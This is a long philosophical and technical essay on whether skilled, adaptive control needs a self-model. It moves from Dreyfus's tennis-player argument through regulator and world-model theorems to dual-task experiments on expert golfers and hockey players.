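# Skilled behaviour without self-monitoring, and whether adaptive control needs a self-model

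## The dispute and the terms needed to judge it

A practised tennis player, absorbed in the game, returns a fast serve without thinking about the angle of her racket, the position of her feet or how well she is playing. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about what such a case shows. Some conclude that an agent can control its behaviour well without any model of itself. Others answer that she did the self-modelling earlier, during years of practice, or that her nervous system still tracks her movements in ways she cannot report.

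In this dispute, a self-model is information that an agent holds about its own body, abilities, processing or future actions and can use to predict or control itself. The player's sense of how far her arm and racket reach would be an example. The question also concerns machines, because people who build robots and software agents have to decide whether to give them such information.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes the tennis case from the player's point of view. A beginner follows instructions, such as keeping the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert feels her arm go up and move into position, and senses only whether she is getting closer to or further from a good fit with the ball, the court and her opponent. "I do not know what I do when I return the ball", Dreyfus writes. He concludes that neither learning nor skilled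 action requires representations in the mind or the brain.

### The inference in four premises

The route from the tennis player to a general claim about control has four steps:

1. Experts act flexibly.
2. They do so without explicit self-monitoring.
3. So they act without a self-model.
4. So self-models are unnecessary for adaptive control.

Explicit self-monitoring means attending to one's own performance while it happens, in a way one can report, as when a tennis player notices that her wrist is too loose. Flexible behaviour means responding differently to the same stimulus when goals or conditions differ, as when she returns the same serve deep or short depending on where her opponent stands. Adaptive control means keeping behaviour on target when the goal, the surroundings or the agent itself changes, for instance when she plays in a strong wind or with a strained shoulder.

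This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Dow (2015), in *Just doing what I do*, finds a shorter argument in Dreyfus, that expert action sometimes involves flow, the experience of complete immersion in an activity, and that action in flow leaves no room for self-awareness. Since that conclusion is about awareness, premises 3 and 4, which are about information and what control requires, need separate support.

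One weakness is that the argument shifts from "flexibly" in premise 1 to "adaptive control" in premise 4, and the two are not the same. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master chess player can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. A repertoire of that size could produce very flexible behaviour in any situation that resembles practice. But a player with a strained shoulder built her repertoire with a healthy one, so her situation no longer resembles practice. Evidence that experts are flexible therefore doesn't show how they cope when they themselves have changed.

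Adaptive control also has simple forms. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) defines it as adjusting control through sensory feedback in a closed loop. A runner corrects her stride without attending to the sensations in her legs, and a robot tightens its grip on a slipping object without updating any internal state. Such feedback reduces the need to predict exactly how an action will affect the agent and its surroundings, although the agent must still estimate states and stay stable despite noise and delay. If the robot's grip adjustment counts as adaptive control, premise 4 may be true for reasons unrelated to expertise. Anyone who defends or attacks the premise therefore has to say how large a change an agent must handle for its control to count as adaptive.

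The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is valid only if every self-model is explicit, and Dreyfus gives a reason to doubt that. In a 2007 passage that Dow quotes, he denies that the absorbed expert has even an implicit ego, but he grants that the brain can compare current performance with past performance and send an alarm when something goes wrong. The philosopher Dan Zahavi, in *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority*, paraphrases the idea as silent guidance, which the performer notices only when a deviation sets off the alarm. A mechanism that compares a player's performance with her past performance holds information about her actions. If it also helps to correct them, it fits the definition of a self-model, whether or not she can describe it. Psychologists would call this unreported monitoring, meaning tracking of one's own actions or errors that affects behaviour but that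 the performer cannot describe.

Theories of consciousness allow the same gap between having a self-model and knowing about it. In *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024) propose that a person who "loses herself" in flow gives great weight to the expected sensory consequences of her own actions. On their account, her reflective sense of herself fades while a bodily, unreflective self-awareness remains. *Learning to be conscious* likewise describes a brain that unconsciously learns to redescribe its own activity to itself. Both are theoretical proposals. They show that premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, but not that premise 3 is false.

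Dreyfus has a second argument for premise 3, based on Walter Freeman's neuroscience. In Freeman's theory, learning adjusts the connections between neurons, creating a kind of landscape of energy levels. Sensory input places the brain's activity somewhere on this landscape, and the activity then moves towards a nearby low point, as a river runs downhill without representing where it will end. If Freeman is right, the player needs no representation of her goal. She may still have information about herself, however, since learning may well have shaped the landscape to fit the reach of her arm and the speed of her swing. Dreyfus allows that such a low point is a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action. That weak sense may be enough for a self-model, if a self-model is understood as usable information.

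### The reply from training

Premise 4 faces another difficulty, because premises 1 to 3 describe how experts perform but not how they acquired the skill. Training time is when an agent forms a skill or policy, and performance time is when the agent uses it. A policy is the rule, learned or built in, by which an agent turns what it perceives and remembers into actions. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, gives "approach" and "flee" as examples of broad policies, which a controller then turns into particular movements. A stored routine is a response or policy that was shaped by training and that the agent later runs without working it out again. The player's practised slice against a wide serve could be an example.

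Practised skills also acquire automaticity, meaning that they run fast and with little attention. In *When Skill Becomes Automatic*, Baars describes an experiment by Langer and Imber in which people recoded sentences. Those who had practised on two sentences said they were conscious of the details, while those who had practised on six said the task had become automatic and could name fewer of its steps. Practice had evidently reduced what people could report about the task.

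In artificial agents the two periods can be easier to separate. *System-One RSI* (2026) compares training fast agents to building muscle memory, with deliberate understanding of a task guiding targeted practice so that the knowledge becomes available for quick action. But agents can also learn during performance time. Borotschnig's system stores memories while acting, separately from the training of its parameters, and a tennis player picks up an opponent's habits during a match.

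The offline-training reply is the claim that skilled performance needs no concurrent self-model because earlier training adjusted the routines it uses. If that is correct, someone who watches only the finished performance will miss the adjustment. Räz (2016) provides part of the background in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, where he argues that agency presupposes control and that agents acquire control by learning.

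Two forum posts come closest to stating the whole exchange. *The Astronaut and the Planet Part I* pictures the conscious self as an astronaut mapping a planet, which stands for the rest of the mind and body, and raises the question of why the astronaut is needed if the planet does nearly everything. The sequel, *The Astronaut and the Planet* (epicurus, 2025), answers that the self-model acts as a coach. A player who has just faulted on a serve considers her wrist movement or shot placement and ignores the crow that flew overhead, because her model of herself and the game has already picked out the plausible causes. She therefore needs fewer attempts to improve. When she returns a volley, a trained reaction takes over, which epicurus likens to a machine that has learned by trial and error which action brings a reward in each situation.

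The coaching story is plausible, but epicurus offers it as speculation and reports no results from the small experiments he mentions. He also equates the self-model with the conscious, narrating self, the same assumption that undermined the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Neither he nor Dreyfus sets out the inference and the reply in full. Like the four premises, the reply is a reconstruction, drawn from phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience), the psychology of skill and writing on AI.

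The reply is also ambiguous. Everyone who gives it concedes that performance may need no self-model. Some may mean only that training shaped the routines, by whatever process. That claim is consistent with premise 4 and explains why experts do so well. Others may mean that training itself needs a self-model, because the learner has to work out which of her own movements caused the fault. This stronger claim contradicts premise 4.

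Dreyfus would reject the stronger claim, since he thinks that neither learning nor skilled action needs representations. His example is a simulated neural network whose connections a trainer modifies until each input yields the right output. Even epicurus accepts that people learn to ride a bicycle without a detailed conscious model of how they steer. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) calls the general case "control without representation": a mechanism changes a rule, but the system represents neither the rule nor the change. One example is gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. The paper attributes this self-modification to the parameters and the optimizer (the program that makes the changes) together, not to the passively trained network alone.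 A similar question arises for the tennis player, since some of the information about her errors may have been in her coach's head. Whether training used a self-model therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent.

Another possibility, which the offline-training reply leaves out, is that experts still regulate themselves while they play but no longer notice it. This would follow if, as *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) proposes, practice turns self-regulation into a procedure, just as it does with motor skills. A person would at first control their attention or emotions using knowledge they can state, and later do so automatically during performance. The paper calls this automatic control "offline", meaning largely outside working memory, whereas in the offline-training reply the word means before the performance. The paper leaves comparison with data from actual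 training to future research.

### Grades of self-model

People who disagree about whether control needs a self-model often have different amounts of self-knowledge in mind. Three grades cover most of the range.

| Grade | What the information concerns | In the tennis player |
|---|---|---|
| Body calibration | The current state of the body and its tools | How far her arm and racket reach, and how a heavier racket slows her swing |
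| Knowledge of abilities | What the agent can and cannot do in a given situation | Which serves she can reach, and which shots she can rely on when tired |
| Self-narrative | Who the agent is over time | Her belief that she is a player who loses tie-breaks |

Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, work with the two lower grades. Their "active self" is the information an agent holds at a given moment about its abilities and its body, but not its identity or personality. They describe an inline skater who at first needs her full attention to cover a few metres, later skates while talking to a friend, and walks normally as soon as she takes the skates off. They say that this ability must depend on some representation of oneself. The example does not prove this, because two stored routines, one for skates and one for shoes, would produce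 the same switch. Immediate success with footwear she had never worn would be harder to explain by stored routines.

Many philosophers distinguish levels of experience rather than levels of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* describes a minimal self-consciousness that belongs to all conscious experience and precedes introspection and self-narrative. This ordering resembles the one in the table but measures something different, since a robot could hold exact data about the length of its arm without experiencing anything. Bennett's *No Selves, No Consciousness* offers another hierarchy, whose lowest level separates what an agent caused from what it merely observed. He argues that human-like consciousness requires such a hierarchy, but adaptive control may require less.

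Whether adaptive control needs a self-model can depend entirely on how simple a self-model is allowed to be. Borotschnig designs a controller that tracks its own unmet needs and uses them to select actions, but he does not let it represent that it has internal states. He says the design carries no commitment to a self-model. On the broad definition, however, the record of unmet needs is already a self-model of the simplest sort, because it is information about the agent that helps to control it. Two people who agree on every detail of the controller could therefore still disagree about whether it has a self-model.

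### Necessary, useful and present

A self-model is present if the agent contains one. It is useful if the agent does better with it than without it. It is necessary if no agent without one could reach a stated level of success on a stated range of tasks.

Each claim calls for different evidence. Finding a self-model in every expert examined would show that self-models are common among experts, but they might still contribute nothing to the experts' play. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* distinguishes representation without control from representation that plays a causal role in what the system does. If disrupting a player's self-model made her play much worse, that would show that she depends on it, though a player trained in another way might not. A single agent is enough to refute a claim of necessity, provided that it succeeds at the stated tasks and lacks a self-model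 of the grade in question. The absorbed tennis player would be such an agent only if premise 3 were secure.

Whether a self-model is necessary also depends on the tasks. The forum essay *Does robust agency require a self?* argues that robust, general agency in changing or hostile environments requires an agent to maintain a self distinct from its surroundings. Its author concedes that capable but narrow systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, may not need one, and calls the larger thesis speculative. The essay uses "self" to mean a process by which an agent keeps itself going, which is more than a store of information. Formal arguments for necessity define the tasks and the standard of success more precisely.

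### The questions in order

Judging the inference requires answering seven questions. The first is what is being claimed, because the same experiment can count for or against the claim depending on the grade of self-model and the kind of control meant.

1. Which grade of self-model do people say is necessary, for which tasks, and on what arguments?
2. Do experts really perform without monitoring themselves, or do they only seem to?
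3. Where they report no monitoring, does some tracking of their own actions continue that they cannot describe?
4. What did training store, and what does the performer still compute during performance?
5. How far does trained behaviour stretch when the body or the task changes?
6. What happens to an artificial agent's behaviour when researchers remove its self-model or give it one, and how can they detect one that nobody designed?
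7. Must capable AI agents model themselves in order to act well?

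## Which kind of self-model is said to be necessary, and on what arguments

The best-known formal argument that control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must match the structure of the system it regulates. Critics have since argued that the theorem establishes much less than its title suggests. A proof of the title's full claim would seem to settle the dispute in favour of self-models, because a tennis player regulates her own body, among other things. More recent theorems define a model more strictly and show that some agents must have one, though it is a model of their environment.

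### Regulators and their models

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the theorem's three variables as a system, a regulator that receives an input from the system, and an output that depends on both. In the standard example, which *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also uses, the regulator is a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature. A regulator is good if it minimises the entropy of the output, that is, makes the output as predictable as possible.

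Suppose that on cold mornings a thermostat sometimes turned the heating fully on and sometimes only halfway. The room temperature would vary unnecessarily, and a thermostat that always responded the same way on such mornings would keep it steadier. A regulator that works as well as possible and is no more complex than necessary therefore gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping from states to responses as a model.

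Their critics accept the mapping but object to calling it a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which could assign the same action to every state. A heater that is always on, for example, has such a policy but holds no information about the weather. A reader who commented on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* also objects that low entropy, the theorem's measure of success, is not the same as a good outcome. For example, a thermostat that kept the room at a constant 45 degrees would score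 perfectly.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains it with three components: a controller, the "plant" it controls (here the room and its heater), and an outside source of signals such as the weather. To cancel every signal of a given type exactly, even when the plant's properties vary a little, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those signals. To cancel a steady draught, it needs an integrator, which adds up past errors and so keeps raising the heating until the error is zero. If the disturbance rises and falls regularly, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency. The classical proof applies to linear systems whose properties do not change over time, and nonlinear versions need further assumptions. An ordinary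 on/off thermostat has no integrator, so the temperature keeps fluctuating around its target, but people still find the room comfortable.

When a player moves her arm, the arm is part of the plant, the system being controlled. The internal model principle requires the controller to have a model of the disturbances, but only to be able to stabilise the plant. So she could satisfy the principle with a model of a gusting wind and no model of her arm. She would need a self-model only if the disturbance came from her own body, such as a tremor with a regular rhythm.

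Ruffini's own theorem does not assume linearity, but it uses "model" in a weaker sense. He compares the length of the output's shortest description with the regulator on and off. If switching it on shortens the description by many bits, the regulator and the world probably share structure, so that knowing one helps to describe the other. Under a prior that favours short programs, the support for an explanation of the output roughly halves for every bit by which the shared information falls short of that saving, so ten missing bits reduce it about a thousandfold. By this standard even the on/off thermostat contains a model, because its rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room, though Ruffini does not claim that the regulator holds a replica of anything.

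Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat the model as an observer's interpretation. The observer first decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of those combinations form a set that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. A shivering animal, for example, "believes" that it is in weather where shivering keeps it alive. They prove that beliefs attributed in this way change consistently as sensory input arrives, as if the agent were ruling out possibilities and sometimes forgetting a detail.

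Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The theorem also applies to agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but even then the model is of the environment. Whether that includes the body depends on where the observer draws the agent's boundary, as with the tennis player and her coach. An observer who drew it around the brain would count muscles and skin as environment, and would then find beliefs about the body.

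### From many-step goals to a world model

Richens and colleagues use a stricter notion. A world model is information in an agent that predicts what follows from each action in each situation. In their mathematics it consists of estimates of the transition probabilities, the chances that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They prove that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of goals with several steps, anyone who knows its policy can calculate such a model from it. The proof rests on these assumptions:

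- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, observes the whole state and never randomises. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.
- For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

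The number δ measures regret, the fraction by which an agent's success rate falls short of the best possible on the same task. An agent that succeeds 63 per cent of the time where 70 per cent is possible has a δ of 0.1.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot's gripper holds a certain cup in 70 per cent of attempts. Someone gives the robot a goal with two alternatives, holding the cup at most *k* times in ten attempts or holding it more than *k* times, and its actions reveal which one it has chosen. It has to make every attempt in the same way, so it cannot drop the cup on purpose. An optimal robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or more, because the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An observer who sees only these choices can conclude that the median number of successes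 is seven, and so that the gripper works about 70 per cent of the time. More attempts give a finer estimate.

An imperfect agent may change its choice too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. For a true probability *P* and an estimate *P̂*, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 100 and δ is 0.05, the error is at most 0.073. For a poor agent, with a δ of 0.9, the limit is 0.22 at *n* = 100 but only 0.022 at *n* = 10,000. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore carry accurate information if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, with *n* at 100 and δ at 0.05, the error can be as large as 0.0046, more than four times the probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and contain no information about a joint that sticks once in a thousand movements.

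Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and those trained on longer recordings could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the third assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*. This shows that the procedure can tolerate such failures in a tiny environment, but not how well it would work on a robot.

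The result doesn't extend to goals that the agent must reach on its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for all such goals places no limit on the transition probabilities. A player who cares only about landing her next shot has to know which shot is more likely to land, and she makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.5 and 0.2. If she is betting on a hundred attempts, the right choice depends on the actual probability.

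Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to randomising agents and to partially observable environments. Randomising agents must still carry information about their environment, but the model an observer can extract from them is less accurate.

### Nayebi's bound, with numbers

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows the agent to randomise, and requires low regret only on average over the bets. His proof begins with a single bet. Suppose that one option succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent picks the worse option with probability *w*. Its chance of success is then 0.7 − 0.4*w*. The best possible chance is 0.7, so its regret is 0.4*w*/0.7, or about 0.571*w*. An agent that chooses wrongly one time in ten has a regret of 0.057, and an agent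 whose regret is at most 0.05 chooses wrongly at most 8.75 per cent of the time.

The margin is the distance between the better chance and one half, here 0.2. For a margin *m*, regret equals *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*). Mistakes add little regret when the margin is small. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always chose the worse option would have a regret of only 0.04. Low regret is therefore almost no evidence of what the agent knows about chances close to one half.

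To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi uses bets like those about the cup. He adds up the policy's probabilities of choosing "more than *k*" over all values of *k*, subtracts one half and divides by *n*. The optimal robot makes that choice for the seven values from 0 to 6, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65, against a true value of 0.7. If the average regret over all such bets is at most δ̄, the average error of these estimates is at most

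*t*/√*n* + δ̄/*c*, plus a term of order 1/*n*,

where *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and *t* = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)]. The symbol γ stands for a margin, chosen freely, below which the proof treats a bet as uninformative. The first part of the bound allows for those uninformative bets, and the second allows for mistakes on the others.

With a γ of 0.2, *c* is 0.571 and *t* is 1.53. If *n* is 100 and the average regret is 0.05, the first part is 0.153 and the second is 0.0875, so the average error is at most about 0.24. The neglected term could add as much as about 0.04. If *n* is 1, the first part alone exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any size of error, which agrees with what Richens and colleagues found for one-step goals.

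An error limit of 0.24 is weak. In an environment with 20 states, the chances of all possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Guessing zero for every transition would therefore give an average error of 0.05 with no knowledge of the environment. For the theorem to guarantee a smaller error than that, the agent must do better on longer goals. With *n* at 10,000 and an average regret of 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.033. Actual errors may be much smaller than the limit, since Nayebi notes that one step of his proof is deliberately loose. But whether the theorem proves that a particular agent has an accurate model depends on the values of *n* and regret.

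Nayebi then considers agents that cannot observe the whole state and that bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. To keep average regret low, such an agent must choose correctly on most bets where one outcome is clearly more likely, but its choices reveal only whether the event is more likely than not. A player can know that she will probably reach a ball without knowing whether "probably" means 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose repeatedly between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with different known odds each time. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, his bound limits the typical (root-mean-square) error to 0.15.

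### From the world to the self

These theorems are about environments, but the state of an environment can include the agent's body. The robot's 70 per cent success rate depends on the strength of its gripper as well as on the surface of the cup. Information about this rate is knowledge of abilities, the middle of the three grades of self-model. It falls short of body calibration, because a weak gripper with a dry cup and a strong gripper with a wet one could both succeed 70 per cent of the time. Only tasks that vary the cup and the gripper separately would require the robot to tell the two causes apart. The theorems do not involve self-narrative.

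The requirement also covers only what the tasks test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that competence at every goal is generally unattainable, and that good performance requires an accurate model only of the transitions on which that performance has been verified. Nayebi likewise observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

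Changes in the agent itself are a further problem. Richens and colleagues assume that transition probabilities stay fixed and that the agent can return to any earlier state. A tennis player's strained shoulder changes the probabilities. A theorist could keep them fixed by including the shoulder's condition in the state, but a permanent injury would still violate the second assumption, because the player could never return to her uninjured state. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is therefore about new goals in an unchanging world, whereas adaptive control includes coping with changes in the agent. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that agents that adapt to changed environments must learn a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

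Nayebi's work offers another way to deal with changes in the body. He considers an agent whose tasks come from several "regimes", hidden conditions that affect which bet is right. If two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent whose memory treats them alike must get at least one wrong. To keep regret low, the agent's memory must therefore track the regime wherever it changes the right bet. Nayebi compares such memory to emotions and bodily drives, and does not apply the result to differences between bodies, but only a short inference is needed to do so. If each body is a regime, an agent trained across varied bodies must keep track of which body it has.

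Suppose one policy controls a robot with either a long arm or a short one, and its camera image looks the same in both cases. For a cup at a certain distance, the long arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the short arm with probability 0.3, and the robot has to bet on success or failure. A policy that cannot tell the arms apart must bet the same way for both. Whatever mixture of bets it uses, its average regret over the two arms is half of 0.571, or 0.286. It can do better only if something in its memory, perhaps the results of its last few movements, differs between the arms.

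The inference does not always hold. If cups at that distance make up a tenth of the tests and the policy is perfect on the rest, its average regret is 0.029, so it would meet a requirement of 0.05 without tracking which arm it has. If the camera shows the arm, the policy needs no memory of it. If some way of reaching works well with both arms, there are no opposite bets, and the policy does not need to track the arm. Experiments are needed to find out whether robots trained on varied bodies do keep track of which body they have.

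Good performance also does not require an agent to know what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves that even a perfect set of transition probabilities does not determine this. Suppose that a player faults half the time with either of two grips. The wind might decide each serve regardless of grip, or each gust might ruin one grip and favour the other. The success rates are the same in both cases, but only in the second would changing her grip have saved the serve she has just missed. A learner faces the same kind of question when she asks which of her movements caused a fault. So the theorems don't support the stronger form of the offline-training reply, on which training requires a self-model that can answer such questions.

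They also do not require the agent to consult anything while it acts. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. In Nayebi's procedure, too, the observer assembles the model from the policy's responses to many different bets. A very large table of stored routines, one for each goal and history, would give the same responses as a planner with a map of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly.

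The mathematics supports only the claim that if an agent does very well on long tasks, and success depends on facts about its own body, then its policy carries information about those facts. This contradicts the view that adaptive control needs no self-model, but only if information spread across stored routines counts as a self-model. It does on the broad definition, because the routines use the information to control the agent. Showing that an agent needs a separate component that it can consult, and apply to a task it has never trained on, will require another kind of evidence.

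### Arguments from philosophy and psychology

Julian Hauser argues from the nature of flexible behaviour that a self-model is necessary. *Why know myself?* defines an agent as flexible when its behaviour is not simply a function of its sensory input. Hauser writes this as O = f(I, x1, x2...), where O is the output, I is the input and each x is a further parameter with which the agent represents the world. In his example, a man called Arsenius comes across a construction site on his way to work. The next day he takes a different route, although the view from his front door is the same, so some parameter must have changed.

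Hauser distinguishes four grades of flexibility:

1. Simple flexibility, in which some parameter besides the input affects the response.
2. Increased flexibility, in which the agent has more such parameters.
3. Massive flexibility, in which it has a massive number of them.
4. Sophisticated flexibility, in which the parameters capture objective relations between objects or events.

Hauser claims that self-models are advantageous for massive flexibility and necessary for sophisticated flexibility. By a self-model he means something like a map with a "you are here" marker. An ant that navigates by dead reckoning has no such map and stores where things are relative to its current position, so it has to revise every stored value whenever it moves. An agent with a map of a thousand landmarks only has to move the marker. He adds that an agent that represents everything relative to its own current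 state cannot, even in principle, represent a relation between two other things.

The argument from principle is open to two objections. The first is that an agent could work out an objective relation from values that all refer to itself. If an ant has its nest ten metres to the north and some food four metres to the north, subtraction gives six metres between them, and that distance stays the same wherever the ant goes. The second is that an agent could have the map without the marker. A Go program responds to relations between the stones on a board but has no position of its own on the board to mark. Hauser could reply that an agent that moves through space must know where it is before it can use a map, which is plausible for navigation. But that would show only that the agent needs to know its position, not how far its arm reaches or how reliable its backhand is. The tennis player who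 returns the same serve deep or short needs only the simplest of the four grades, and Hauser doesn't claim that this grade requires a self-model.

In *Why should any body have a self?*, Hohwy and Michael derive self-models from a general theory of the brain. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its model of the world to reduce its errors. The agent's body is one of the causes of that input. A light may disappear for a moment because someone waved a hand in front of it, or because the viewer blinked. A chair may creak because the person sitting in it has gained weight. Leaving out such causes would make predictions worse, so the brain comes to represent the body the same way it represents everything else.

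Hohwy and Michael extend the reasoning from body calibration to deeper causes of behaviour and to self-narrative. Someone who keeps leaving parties early may explain it by growing introversion, depression, or the decline of her social scene. Over time the brain builds a model of the character traits, desires and habits that produce the person's behaviour. The two identify the self with those inner causes, and describe the model as something like an answer to what kind of agent one is.

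The argument is much more convincing for the lower levels of the self-model. If the theory is right, a brain that predicts the visual effects of blinking must have some information about blinking. But a system could reduce most of its moment-to-moment errors without any concept of introversion, and a player can correct her swing without a theory of her character. Even if a self-model improves prediction, it does not follow that control would fail without one. Hohwy and Michael also ask how a self-model could be accurate when it influences behaviour and is therefore one of the causes it has to represent. They answer that people learn from infancy to model other agents and then bring their own behaviour into line with those models. If so, a self-narrative can be accurate partly because the person has come to behave as it describes. That may make her more predictable to herself and others, but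 it gives no reason to think that she needs the narrative to return a serve.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, an important influence on this approach, describes the self-model as an "inner image of the organism as a whole" that is part of the organism's model of the world. In the passage that Hohwy and Michael quote, he uses it to explain how a consciously experienced first-person perspective develops. He also regards it as a tool the organism uses to control itself. The two claims need separate support, because something that explains conscious experience might still be unnecessary for control. A controller could combine separate information about its arm, balance and fatigue without forming an image of the whole organism.

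The neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes a narrower claim about control. According to his attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it to direct attention. The theory appeals partly because engineers often find that a controller works better with a model of the thing it controls. But neither classic result shows that a controller must have one. Conant and Ashby's theorem yields only a fixed mapping from states to responses. The internal model principle requires a copy of the outside signals, not of the system being controlled, which here would be attention. Simple feedback might also be enough, if the brain could detect that attention had drifted and pull it back. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether an attention schema improves control by building artificial networks that have one.

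## Checking whether experts monitor themselves while they perform

The argument from expertise depends on the claim that experts act without explicit self-monitoring. Theorems about regulators cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on what people attend to while they perform. The claim can mean that experts never attend to their own performance, that they don't need to attend to it all the time, or that they perform worse when they attend to their movements. The argument needs something close to the first meaning, but most of the experiments test whether experts need to monitor themselves or perform worse when they do.

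### Why experts seem not to monitor themselves

The psychologists Fitts and Posner proposed in 1967 that people learn a skill in three stages (summarised in Terrien, Huet and colleagues, 2024, *Documenting and analyzing pre-reflective self-consciousness underlying ongoing performance optimization in elite athletes*). In the cognitive stage, a beginner moves inaccurately and relies on explicit rules. In the associative stage, her performance becomes steadier, and she attends to particular details of the movement. In the autonomous stage, she performs consistently with little or no conscious attention.

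Dreyfus's five-stage model ends in much the same way, with an expert who is absorbed in the activity, like the tennis player in his example. Some athletes agree with him. *Meshed Architecture of Performance as a Model of Situated Cognition* (Gallagher and Varga, 2020) quotes the Sri Lankan cricketer Kumar Sangakkara, who said that in batting "you have to be mindless" and let the body work without the mind taking control.

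Reports of flow support the same conclusion, but performers can describe flow only by interrupting it or remembering it later. Memory is a poor guide to whether they monitored themselves. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised searching lists of words for members of a category. As they became faster and more accurate, they remembered fewer of the words they had searched. Fisk and Schneider concluded that practice had reduced attention to the details of the task. A tennis player who remembers nothing of a rally could therefore have played it without monitoring herself, or could have monitored herself briefly and forgotten it. Conventions also influence what athletes report. Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, suggest that talk about flow may partly grow out of social activities and may not simply describe a distinct psychological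 process.

In Langer and Imber's experiment, a few minutes' practice at recoding sentences reduced what people could report about the task. The experimenters then called some of the volunteers bosses and others assistants, although everyone did the same task. According to Baars, assistants who had practised on six sentences made four times as many errors as before and took 40 per cent longer, while those who had practised on only two did as well as the bosses. Baars explains that the highly practised assistants could not observe the details of their own work, so they had no evidence against the suggestion that they were doing badly.

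This result is a problem for the view that automatic performance uses no information about the self. If Baars is right, the assistants' false belief about their own competence harmed their performance precisely when the task had become automatic.

### Experiments that direct attention

Psychologists can also test monitoring by giving performers a second task, which avoids relying on their reports. If a skill needs constant attention, the second task should harm it. Allport and colleagues found in 1972 that skilled pianists could sight-read music while repeating words they heard, with no significant loss. Leavitt later asked ice hockey players to name shapes on a screen while they steered a puck through a slalom. The experienced players coped, and the novices got much worse. However, novices often look down at the puck, so they may have got worse because they had to look away from it, and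 not because the second task took up their attention in general.

*When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) describes how Beilock, Wierenga and Carr avoided this problem with a listening task. Experienced golfers putted as accurately while listening for a target word as they did in silence. In a surprise test, they also recognised as many of the words as when listening was their only task. Novices did worse at both putting and remembering.

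Beilock, Carr and colleagues then compared distraction with attention to the skill itself. They recruited 21 university students who had played at least two years of high school varsity golf or had a handicap below 8. Each student took 20 practice putts from between 1.2 and 1.5 metres, followed by 20 putts in each of two conditions. In the distraction condition, the golfers listened to tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. In the skill-focused condition, they monitored the swing of the club and said "stop" when the club came to rest. The balls stopped on average 15.1 cm from the target in practice, 13.7 cm with distraction and 19.4 cm with attention to the swing. The difference between practice and distraction was not statistically significant, but the golfers were significantly less accurate when they monitored the swing.

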